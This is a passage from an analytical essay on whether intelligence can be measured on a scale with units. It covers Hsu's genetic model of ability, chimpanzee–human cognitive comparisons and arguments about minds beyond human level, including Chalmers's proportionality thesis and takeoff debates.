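Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. He added that this stretch was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is still longer than the weeks or months that some people in this debate had expected.

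Katja Grace of AI Impacts has a more basic objection to the narrow picture. Her article *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) describes a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some are fast and others barely crawl. A slow one with a broken fuel tank might need an afternoon's repair, while an inventor whose first car is just as slow might need two centuries of design work to build a rocket car. The most able people may likewise have the same design as everyone else, with fewer faults. New harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to design a better brain.

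If Grace is right, the differences among people are poor evidence of how quickly engineers can improve a machine. But they suggest that a person without such faults could be more able than anyone born so far.

### Combining the favourable variants

Hsu estimates how much more able people could be. He argues that roughly 10,000 places in the genome account for most of the genetic variation in intelligence, that each has a small effect, and that the effects are approximately additive.

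Suppose a person has a 10% chance of carrying an unfavourable variant at each of these places, and every such variant lowers ability by the same amount. The average person then carries 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 of them. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so someone two standard deviations above average in ability carries 940. Hsu suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann might have been six standard deviations above average, which would mean about 820 unfavourable variants. A person with none would be 1,000 / 30, or about 33, standard deviations above average. The chance of being born with such a genome is 0.9^10,000, or about one in 10^458, so we would not expect anyone to have had one.

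Hsu's own figure is about 100 standard deviations. It comes from a rule of thumb that ignores how common the variants are, and it fits the case where favourable and unfavourable variants are equally common. The rarer the unfavourable ones are, the less there is to gain by removing them:

| Chance of an unfavourable variant at each place | Number the average person carries | Standard deviation | Most that removing them could add |
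|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 100 standard deviations |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 | 33 standard deviations |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 10 standard deviations |

Even the last row leaves room above von Neumann, but the figure of 10,000 places is rough. Hsu based it on a signal of about 40 variants per standard deviation, in samples where the noise was between 50 and 100. The model also includes only genes. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, a genetic standard deviation equals about 10.6 IQ points instead of 15, and 33 of them would add about 350 points instead of 500.

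Selective breeding has greatly changed plants and animals. Hsu cites a maize experiment that has run for more than 100 generations. The strains selected for high and low oil content now differ by 32 times the original standard deviation, though that gap combines selection in both directions. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. These examples make it hard to reject Hsu's argument merely because the numbers are large.

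The method of raising human intelligence that is closest to practice is choosing among embryos during fertility treatment. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated that choosing the best of ten would add 11.5 IQ points on average. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among embryos from the same parents, and the best of ten draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit at 9 points if the choice relies on common genetic variants.

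A single choice of this sort has far too small an effect to produce the people in Hsu's argument. Shulman and Bostrom thought much larger changes would be possible if laboratories could grow eggs and sperm from stem cells. Laboratories could then breed several generations of embryos in a fraction of the time it takes a child to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection* says the process could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations.

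### Extending the line beyond anyone alive

In the model with 1,000 unfavourable variants, practically everyone alive carries between 820 and 1,180. Hsu extrapolates in a straight line from that range to zero, but the true relationship might be curved. For example, the benefit of removing one variant might shrink in proportion to the number left. If so, the benefit would differ from the average by no more than 6% for the 95% of people who carry between 940 and 1,060, and researchers could easily mistake the curve for a straight line. Yet removing all 1,000 variants would bring only half the gain expected from a straight line.

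Hsu expects a straight line among existing people because, when variants are rare, two particular ones that interact will seldom occur in the same person, so interactions explain little of the difference between people. He doesn't deny that genes interact in complex ways. But if interactions are hard to see in existing people, studies of them are weak evidence about a genome unlike any of theirs.

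The straight line may also be partly a product of the IQ scale. The number of unfavourable variants per person follows a bell curve because it is the sum of many independent chances. IQs follow one because the tests are scored to produce it. If ability depended only on the number of variants, IQ would fall in a straight line as that number rose, even if each variant cut ability by a fixed percentage. Maize breeders avoid this problem because they can weigh the oil, and a gram of oil is the same amount in an ordinary plant as in one with more oil than any before it.

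Another objection is that if small genetic changes could make us much more intelligent, natural selection should already have spread them. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that this hasn't happened because improvements have drawbacks, and they consider an all-round "supermind" extremely unlikely. A wider pelvis would make it easier for women to give birth to babies with large heads, but harder to walk upright. Concentration helps only up to a point, because someone who never gives up on one approach can't try a better one. In one study they cite, the stimulant modafinil improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not of those with higher IQs. They also mention a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits. He complained that he couldn't remember faces because their expressions kept changing.

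Trade-offs like these would limit the gain from removing variants that help in one way and harm in another, but not from removing variants that only do harm. If most unfavourable variants are recent harmful mutations, as Grace suggests they may be, then selection is still removing them as new ones appear. Their presence wouldn't reflect the best balance, and removing them need not have any drawback. Some of the trade-offs also matter less now, since surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. How much room there is above the most able people therefore depends on how many of the variants only do harm, and we can't learn that from the additive model.

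### What an IQ of 300 would mean

If we consider only genes, someone with 600 unfavourable variants instead of 1,000 would be 13.3 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ of 300. On a normal curve, only about one person in 10^40 would score that high. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so an IQ of 300 doesn't correspond to any actual rank among people.

The older definition, mental age divided by actual age, does give the number a meaning for children. A six-year-old with an IQ of 300 would do as well on the test as an average 18-year-old. But we can't use the definition to predict how that child will do at 30, because average scores stop rising in adulthood.

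We could still use "IQ 300" as shorthand for a genome with 600 unfavourable variants. It would then be a measure of DNA and, like brain volume, wouldn't give us a unit of intelligence.

Hsu believes that some possible genomes would produce people as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal person. In the model, the normal person has 1,000 unfavourable variants, von Neumann has 820 and the new person has 640. The new person would be more able than von Neumann as long as having fewer of these variants still increases ability in people who already have unusually few. This ranking requires no unit of ability, and a test with hard enough questions could confirm it.

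Saying that the new person would be "as far beyond" von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond the normal person does require units of ability. Both gaps are 180 variants, but if ability doubled with every 180 variants lost, the new person's lead over von Neumann would be twice von Neumann's lead over the normal person, and everyone alive today would still have the same IQ.

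## How far apart chimpanzees and humans are

People often use the gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans as a unit, for example by saying that a machine could exceed us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees. Researchers have compared the two species using test batteries, memory tasks and brain measurements. On some of these measures the species are about equal, on others the human figure is two or three times the chimpanzee figure, and on a few chimpanzees score close to zero.

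### The same tests for apes and children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world and six were social. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same margin on both kinds of task.

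| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding food from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Tracking a reward that changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution someone demonstrates | 86% | 10% | 7% |
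| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children were no better overall than the chimpanzees at physical problems but far better at most social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that children later use these skills to acquire the rest of what sets human thinking apart. They also mention the possibility that the human speciality is understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better on the three tasks about physical causes that didn't involve handling a tool.

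Both averages depend on how the tasks are weighted. The social average gives a third of its weight to the copying task, which had only three trials. If all six social tasks counted equally, the children would lead by 72% to 44%, a ratio of 1.6 instead of 2.1. The tie on physical tasks depends heavily on the stick task, which had a single trial. Without it, the children would lead slightly, by 73% to 67%.

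The percentages don't form a ratio scale either. Herrmann and colleagues warn that the absolute values mean little, because on some tasks guessing was right half or a third of the time. If guessing works half the time on the noise task, scores of 85% and 61% mean that the children knew the answer on about 70% of trials and the chimpanzees on about 22%. The children's result would then be 3.2 times the chimpanzees' instead of 1.4 times.

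The battery also doesn't compare adults with adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and some were 21. Human adults would presumably get nearly everything right, so these tasks couldn't measure how far ahead of chimpanzees they are.

### Whether the tests mean the same for both species

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) compares research of this kind to early intelligence testing in the United States, when psychologists mistook immigrants' unfamiliarity with American customs and the English language for low intelligence. It examines nine studies that compared apes' social understanding with children's, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues. In all nine, only the apes were in cages. Most of the apes had also grown up with little exposure to human gestures, whereas the children had seen people point at things every day.

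Such differences can change a result. In one study, researchers placed food six metres from ten apes and toys less than two metres from a group of one-year-olds. About half of the children pointed from where they were, but every ape moved closer before gesturing. The researchers inferred that only humans communicate this way from a distance. When Leavens and colleagues later placed food about as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the children, about half signalled without moving closer. In another study, children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but two apes raised among people did about as well as the children.

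The physical tasks provide a partial check on this criticism. A cage or a strange experimenter should lower all scores, yet the chimpanzees matched the children on physical problems. The children were also shyer than the apes around new people and objects. But inexperience with human gestures would mainly lower the social scores, so the battery can't show how much of the social gap comes from upbringing.

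Apes' scores might also depend on their mood on the day. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues tested this in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023). They gave five tasks to 43 apes at Leipzig Zoo, 24 of them chimpanzees, every two weeks for a year and a half. After the researchers allowed for measurement error, stable differences between individuals accounted for more than 75% of the variation in scores.

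Stable differences need not be inborn. Apes that had spent more of their lives in research tended to do better, and the zoo's two groups of chimpanzees differed enough that the researchers couldn't attribute differences between groups to species. Repetition also mattered. In one task, an experimenter shook an empty cup, and the ape had to infer from the silence that the food was in the other cup. The apes' average stayed at chance for most of the first seven months, but a few individuals later improved suddenly and stayed better. A single early test would have suggested that apes couldn't make this inference.

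Stable scores don't guarantee measurement invariance, and two tasks from the battery suggest that it fails between children and chimpanzees. As a rough check, suppose every participant had their group's average chance of success. On the Rasch model, the stick task would then put chimpanzees 2.3 logits above the children, and the copying task would put them 4.0 logits below. No single difference in ability can explain both results. The scores also correlate differently within each species, and Bohn and colleagues cite later analyses of the battery that found a separate social factor in children but not in apes.

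Comparisons with other animals raise further doubts about what the tasks measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely similar to those of apes. According to *The lemur baseline*, lemurs did better than apes on the tasks about understanding other minds. None of these monkeys or lemurs solved the copying task, which tests social learning, but it required shaking a tube or pushing a stick into it, and their hands may not be nimble enough for that.

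### Memory for numerals

The best-known result in the chimpanzees' favour comes from Kyoto. For *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. They then showed five numerals for a fraction of a second before covering them with white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Random touches would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

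A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79% of trials right when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, which is too short a time to look around the screen. He did about as well at 210 milliseconds as at 650. Nine university students became less accurate as the time got shorter, and none came close to Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds.

But Ayumu had been learning numeral tasks since he was four, while each student did only one session of 50 trials. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice at the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. This shows that humans can perform at this level, but not how many could. Ayumu also wasn't typical of chimpanzees. He was the best of the six in the study, and his mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

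In other research, estimates of working memory, which holds information while we use it, are much higher for humans than for chimpanzees. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, estimate that chimpanzees can hold 2 ± 1 items, compared with the traditional human figure of 7 ± 2. The central figures give a ratio of 3.5, but the ranges allow ratios from about 1.7 (5 to 3) to 9 (9 to 1). Some psychologists put the human limit at about four items, which would reduce the ratio to about two if the chimpanzee figure stayed the same.

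Ayumu's recall of five numerals seems to contradict a limit of three items. He may have remembered the whole screen as a single image, and Inoue and Matsuzawa compare his performance to the detailed visual memory found in some children. If he did remember it as one image, the number of items he held depends on whether we count numerals or images.

Read and colleagues put chimpanzees' working memory at the level of a child of four or five. Christoph Völter, quoted in SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, says that chimpanzees performed like seven-year-olds on a different task that required little training. These comparisons, like the mental ages in early IQ tests, match chimpanzees to children of a certain age but don't show how far a seven-year-old's ability is from an adult's.

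### Brains and neurons

Physical measures such as brain size and neuron count have true zeros. Herrmann and colleagues note that human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes. The human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has estimated that the chimpanzee cortex has around six billion, a ratio of about 2.7.

The neuron counts are less certain than the brain sizes. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies of the human cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. If chimpanzees have six billion, humans have between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many. Each study found that some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. If intelligence were measured in neurons, two people could therefore differ by almost as large a factor as the two species do. Counting is laborious, and direct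 counts from chimpanzees are rare. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) reports counts from the primary visual cortex of a single chimpanzee, which contained about a billion cells of all kinds.

Researchers also disagree about which brain measure to use. Large animals tend to have large brains, so many biologists have used the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Humans score about three times as high as other primates on this measure. But it ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

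*Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined earlier experiments to compare the cognitive performance of non-human primates. A year later, Deaner and other colleagues tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted these results. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, predicted the results well, but measures that corrected for body size did not.

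Deaner still thought some correction was probably necessary. Elephants and whales have larger brains than we do, and men have larger brains than women on average without consistently higher IQs. *A farewell to EQ* proposes a milder correction, in which the brain size expected from body size alone is proportional to body weight to the power of 0.27. If a person weighs 1.5 times as much as a chimpanzee, the person's expected brain size is 1.5^0.27, or about 1.12, times the chimpanzee's. Dividing a threefold advantage in brain size by 1.12 reduces it to about 2.7.

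The choice of correction therefore matters little for humans and chimpanzees, whose bodies are fairly similar in size. But even the best predictor of how species rank doesn't show how much intelligence each extra cubic centimetre of brain adds. Deaner's data also came only from non-human primates, so applying the relationship to humans extends it to a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

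### Technology and language

Ratios of two or three seem far too small when we compare what the two species have achieved. Some wild chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, and the chimpanzee Ai learned to label groups of objects with the right numeral. But chimpanzees have nothing like a technology that each generation extends, or a language in which they can express any number of new thoughts. If we compared the species by machines built or books written, chimpanzees would score zero, so the ratio of human to chimpanzee scores would be undefined.

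Small differences in ability can produce such large differences in results. Suppose that in one species a parent successfully teaches a technique to its offspring 95% of the time, and in another 60% of the time. The first species is only 1.6 times as successful in a single generation, but after ten generations, the chance that the technique has survived in one line of descent is about 60% in the first species and 0.6% in the second, a ratio of about 100. The first species can also build new techniques on the old ones, which widens the gap further.

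Achievements are also a poor measure of an individual mind because they depend on culture. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. People with brains like ours also lived for tens of thousands of years without writing. Measured by achievements, these people would be much closer to chimpanzees than we are, even if they could have learned everything we know.

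### General factors within and between species

If chimpanzees and humans had the same general factor, it might offer a way to compare them. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review the evidence and find it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes several experiments on mice in which a single factor accounted for 38–43% of the variation in performance, close to the human figure of about 40%.

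Similar percentages don't show that the factors have the same cause. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the proposal that, in such tests, animals rely more on learned associations and humans more on rules. Burkart and colleagues agree that a statistical factor is not enough, and call for tests of whether it reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour, particularly in primates.

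There is little evidence of a shared cognitive ability within chimpanzees. In the Leipzig study, apes that did well on one non-social task tended to do well on others, but how well they followed someone's gaze was largely unrelated to their other results. Bohn and colleagues think it is too early to infer a shared ability, since some apes may just be consistently more attentive or motivated. Their sample also combined four ape species rather than chimpanzees alone.

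A factor can also appear when researchers compare the averages of whole species. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, write this factor with a capital G. It need not have the same cause as the factor within a species. For example, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren of different ages because both increase with age, but they aren't necessarily correlated among children of the same age. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* makes a similar point, that correlations across primate species could be spurious. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, go further and argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait that could evolve.

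Even a real general factor across species would have no natural zero or unit, just as g in humans has none. It also might not extend to humans, because the children's advantage in the test battery was mainly in social tasks.

### The distance by each yardstick

Anyone who uses the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a unit for minds more intelligent than ours has to choose one of these measures, and the choice determines whether there is a gap at all.

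| Yardstick | Chimpanzees | Humans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% at age two and a half | No difference |
| Social tasks | 36% | 74% at age two and a half | Humans ahead; the ratio depends on weights and guessing |
| Logits, stick task | 2.3 higher | – | A difference in chimpanzees' favour |
| Logits, copying task | – | 4.0 higher | A difference in humans' favour |
| Five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds | 79% (Ayumu) | About the same after practice | No difference |
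| Items in working memory | 2 ± 1 | 7 ± 2 | A ratio of about 3.5 |
| Age of children with similar working memory | 4–5 or 7, depending on the task | – | A bare ranking |
| Brain size | 1 | About 3 | A ratio of about 3 |
| Neurons in the cortex | About 6 billion | About 16 billion | A ratio of about 2.7 |
| Cumulative technology and open-ended language | Near zero | Extensive | Humans ahead, with no usable ratio |

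## Whether the step from chimpanzee to human points to further steps

The gap between chimpanzees and humans has no agreed size, but people still use it to argue that minds could go far beyond ours:

1. A modest biological change separates humans from chimpanzees, and it brought a vast gain in what a species can do.
2. Nothing marks humans as the end point.
3. So another modest change could bring a comparable gain.

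*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the fullest version of this argument. Yudkowsky thinks human brains differ from chimpanzee brains mainly in how they work, not in their size. He reasons that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a brain four times as large had been enough to make us human, our ancestors would have become human much sooner.

Yudkowsky also sees no sign that better brain design ran into diminishing returns. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been of little use to our ancestors, a more efficient design would have left them with a smaller brain that did the same work on less energy. Instead their brains grew, so the extra thinking must have been worth the extra food it required. He admits that this growth seems to have stopped, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

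In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes our dominance on Earth to our brains rather than our muscles or teeth, and points out that brain power isn't a constant like the speed of light. He has also suggested that we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since we filled that role because we got there first. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached an upper limit. If Bostrom is right, we are near the bottom of the range of minds that can build such a civilisation, but that doesn't show how far the range extends above us.

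### Where the argument needs units

The claim that humans aren't the end point requires only a ranking of minds, because it means that some possible mind ranks above ours. The "vast gain in what a species can do" doesn't require units of intelligence either, if it refers to achievements such as landing on the Moon. But the conclusion is that the next gain could be comparable to the last one. If that means a comparable gain in intelligence, it requires an interval scale, because it compares two differences.

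Suppose a scale puts chimpanzees at 10, humans at 40 and a machine at 70, so that the two steps are equal. Squaring the scores makes the step from human to machine more than twice as large as the step from chimpanzee to human (3,300 against 1,500). Taking square roots instead makes it about a third smaller. Both changes keep the order the same.

Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence rose at least in proportion to the amount of selection behind it also depends on the scale, because a straight line on one scale becomes a flattening curve if we plot the logarithm of intelligence instead. His argument about brain energy is stronger because it compares energy with numbers of offspring, both of which can be measured in units.

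The argument is worth taking seriously even without the word "comparable". Another modest change might allow a mind to cure diseases we can't, or to design a spacecraft in an afternoon, and we could tell whether it had without measuring intelligence. But three rival accounts of how humans got ahead of chimpanzees suggest that the gain can't repeat, or at least not in the same way.

### Universality

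The physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans are universal explainers. On this view, a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that any mind could, and people can add memory with notebooks and computers.

One of his comparisons is with ways of writing numbers. Roman numerals become unwieldy for large numbers, but with ten digits and a rule that a digit's position determines its value, we can write any whole number. A small change turned a limited system into an unlimited one. No later system can repeat that gain, because there are no whole numbers left for it to write. Universality would therefore explain why a small biological change had such large effects and why another wouldn't.

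*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they understand nothing abstract. Humans do understand abstractions, so in his view we can work out a good deal about minds more capable than ours. The paper also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of a computer built around an entire star. We can already calculate how much computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach another star.

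People sometimes defend universality by pointing out that a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation. Yudkowsky replies that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. His example is a person who has tried and failed to learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. If that person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate John von Neumann step by step on a very long paper tape. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

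Deutsch can answer that he means the ability to form explanations, not to follow instructions. That is a better claim, but the mathematics of computers doesn't prove it. People who fail at linear algebra are then a problem for this claim. Either the threshold falls in the middle of the human range, or these people lacked time, interest or a good teacher. A believer in universality can give the second explanation for any failure, which makes the theory hard to test.

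Universality predicts that minds above ours will be faster and remember more, but that nothing they know will be permanently out of our reach. This still allows for enormous differences. Bostrom says an artificial neuron could operate a million times as fast as a biological one. A mind that thought a million times as fast as we do would do a year of human thinking in 32 seconds. A problem that took it a century would take one of us 100 million years, so we couldn't solve it in practice even if we could in principle.

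The best evidence against universality would be useful knowledge that machines could teach one another but that no person could learn, even with decades of good teaching and every available aid.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is now a test case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*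 (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) describes computer checks that confirmed both versions.

Someone who read a line every ten seconds would need almost 24 years of full-time work to read the first version and just over five weeks to read the second. So a person could follow every step given enough time, as universality predicts. But the Lean checker also follows every step, and it would be odd to say that it understands the proof. A person who only checked lines would be in the same position as the one with the paper tape.

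Checking the proof's 17 million lines wouldn't be enough to understand it. Mathematicians who understood it could say which ideas make it work, explain where it would fail if a condition changed, and use the ideas on a different problem. Similarly, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 75 one at a time gives the same answer as multiplying their average by 75. But if the numbers run to 1,000 instead, the person who used the average can answer almost at once, while the other has to start adding again.

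If mathematicians extract the main ideas and teach them to students, universality will have passed a hard test. If experts can still only check the proof in 30 years, while machines routinely use its ideas elsewhere, that will be evidence against universality. A few weeks is too soon for either result. The shorter version is encouraging because it shows that the first version's length was a poor guide to how much there is to understand, but 76,000 lines of code still aren't an explanation.

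Greater speed and memory might explain why a proof came from work with an AI after mathematicians had failed for 167 years, so the proof doesn't refute universality. A more important question is whether notes can replace memory. A notebook can store any number of facts, but a person has to hold two of them in mind together to see a connection between them. People usually manage by grouping many details into one idea, as a chess player sees a familiar formation instead of eight separate pieces. Deutsch may be right if every useful idea can be broken into groups small enough for us. If some can't, a mind with a larger working memory would understand things we could only verify.

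### Accumulated knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that our species owes its achievements mainly to what people learn from one another over generations, and that an individual human brain isn't very impressive without this learning. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, although local people lived there on plants they knew how to prepare. The test results for apes and toddlers fit this account, since the toddlers' lead was mainly in social learning.

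The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, that AI's usefulness should grow more continuously than human evolution suggests. Natural selection in chimpanzees wasn't primarily favouring technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes could still have brought a huge improvement in these abilities. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who may gain little from sharing knowledge even when it helps their whole group. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements as they go.

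Small improvements in copying can have large effects on culture. If each generation has a probability p of passing on a technique correctly, the technique lasts for an average of 1 / (1 − p) generations:

| Chance of passing it on | Average number of generations it lasts |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Going from 90% to 95% doubles a technique's life, while going from 45% to 50% barely changes it. A steady improvement in learning could therefore look like a sudden leap in technology. The table also shows that the gains continue past the human level. Machines can copy what they know almost perfectly, and as Bostrom notes, each new copy can start with everything its predecessors learned.

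Yudkowsky considers the objection that most of the benefit may come from being able to accumulate knowledge at all, with much less to gain from doing it better. He answers that the printing press came after speech and writing, yet seems to have brought larger gains than either. He also doubts that chimpanzees lacked only communication. He thinks that even if we connected their brains so that they could transfer skills directly, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

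Christiano's claim that developers won't miss anything big is also open to doubt. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a comment on the post about takeoffs, takes it as obvious that simple changes could have made chimpanzees better at culture, because humans evolved. It is unclear whether AI developers will overlook similar changes. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them.

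The post also gives rough probabilities for why other animals never developed advanced culture. It assigns 45% to Christiano's explanation that selection didn't directly favour advanced culture, 15% to its being too complex for them, and 40% to its being of little use to animals without strong abilities of other kinds. If the last explanation is right, a machine could also improve suddenly once its other abilities were good enough, even if its developers had aimed for usefulness from the start.

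On the cultural account, a brilliant mind without access to other people's knowledge would achieve little, and minds above ours would be ahead mostly because of how much knowledge they had accumulated and how well they shared it. A machine that surpassed us at science without using human knowledge would be strong evidence against this account. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did something similar in Go, learning from the rules alone and beating an earlier version that had studied human games. But in Go the rules are complete and practice games are quick, whereas a scientist often has to wait months for an experiment.

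The cultural account doesn't imply slow progress either. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the continuous progress Christiano expects is still much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### Language as a step that happens once

Vinding calls symbolic language and cumulative technology "zero-to-one" differences between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have no physics, while ours predicts the motion of the planets very accurately. A more intelligent mind could improve those predictions, but it couldn't repeat the step from no physics to some. Vinding concludes that further improvements will probably be less significant than the original leap.

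This conclusion also requires a scale with units, because the first step need not be the largest. Suppose chimpanzees are at 0, humans at 1 and a machine at 100. The step from 0 to 1 is special because no multiple of 0 gives 1, but the machine's lead over humans is 99 times the human lead over chimpanzees.

Vinding argues more convincingly that some tasks leave little room for improvement. By one estimate, perfect chess would earn an Elo rating of about 3600, only slightly above the strongest program's rating in 2020. The limit is even clearer in noughts and crosses, where a child who has learned never to lose does as well against a perfect opponent as any superintelligence could. Predicting the motions of the planets may also leave little room for improvement, but medicine and engineering seem very unlikely to be close to such a limit.

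Vinding also says that the leap to science and advanced technology came between early humans and people today, not between chimpanzees and early humans. If so, one of the largest gains in history required no new kind of brain. That weakens the claim that a biological change caused the gain, but it also means that a zero-to-one step can occur without any advance sign in the anatomy.

Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, goes much further. He starts from the biologist John Maynard Smith's list of eight major transitions in evolution, which includes the origin of sexual reproduction and human language. Miles argues that language and complex brains allowed people to live in very large groups held together by culture, and that natural selection then stopped favouring higher intelligence. He infers that no species anywhere will evolve to be smarter than we are, and that intelligent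 aliens would have an average IQ of around 100.

As a claim about ability, Miles's limit assumes that culture leaves natural selection nothing to act on, but people in large societies still differ in how many children they have. Average test scores can't establish the limit, because any species would score average on tests normed on its own members. Even if Miles is right about natural selection, his limit doesn't apply to engineers, who can keep improving a machine whether or not the changes help it reproduce.

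If language was a one-time step, minds more intelligent than ours should be better at things we can already do, but have no new faculty as important as language. Finding such a faculty would refute the view that the step was unique. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds but finds it hard to believe that none are left. He suggests some candidates, such as the ability to rewrite one's own code to create a new way of representing each problem, or to transfer a complete skill to another mind. Vinding could reply that these abilities would only be better forms of learning and teaching.

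Our inability to think of a more convincing candidate for a further step is only weak evidence that none exists. An observer who had seen only chimpanzees would probably not have predicted how much a species could gain from language.

### Proportional growth

Chalmers doesn't use chimpanzees. He defines superintelligence as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. To get there, he relies on a premise he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If G(a) is the intelligence of mind a, and G′(a) is the highest intelligence that a could give to a machine, then for any mind a that is more intelligent than b,

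G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose our intelligence is 100 and the best machine we can build is at 110. That machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as we are, so the best machine it can design must be at least 1.1 times as intelligent as our best, or 121. The next is at 133, and so on. If intelligence grows 10% per generation, the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as we are.

Ratios like these are meaningful only on a ratio scale. The table shows the same series of machines on three scales that rank them in the same order. If a machine scores x on the first scale, it scores 100 + 10 × log₁.₁(x / 100) on the second and 200 − 10,000 / x on the third.

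| Generation | First scale | Second scale | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (humans) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 109 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 117 |
| 10 | 259 | 200 | 161 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 600 | 199 |

The proportionality thesis fails on the second scale, because a machine 10% more intelligent than we are designs one only 9% more intelligent than itself. Reaching 100 times the human level takes 990 generations on this scale, compared with 49 on the first. On the third scale, no machine can reach that level, because scores cannot exceed 200. Yet the 50th-generation machine can do exactly the same things whichever scale is used.

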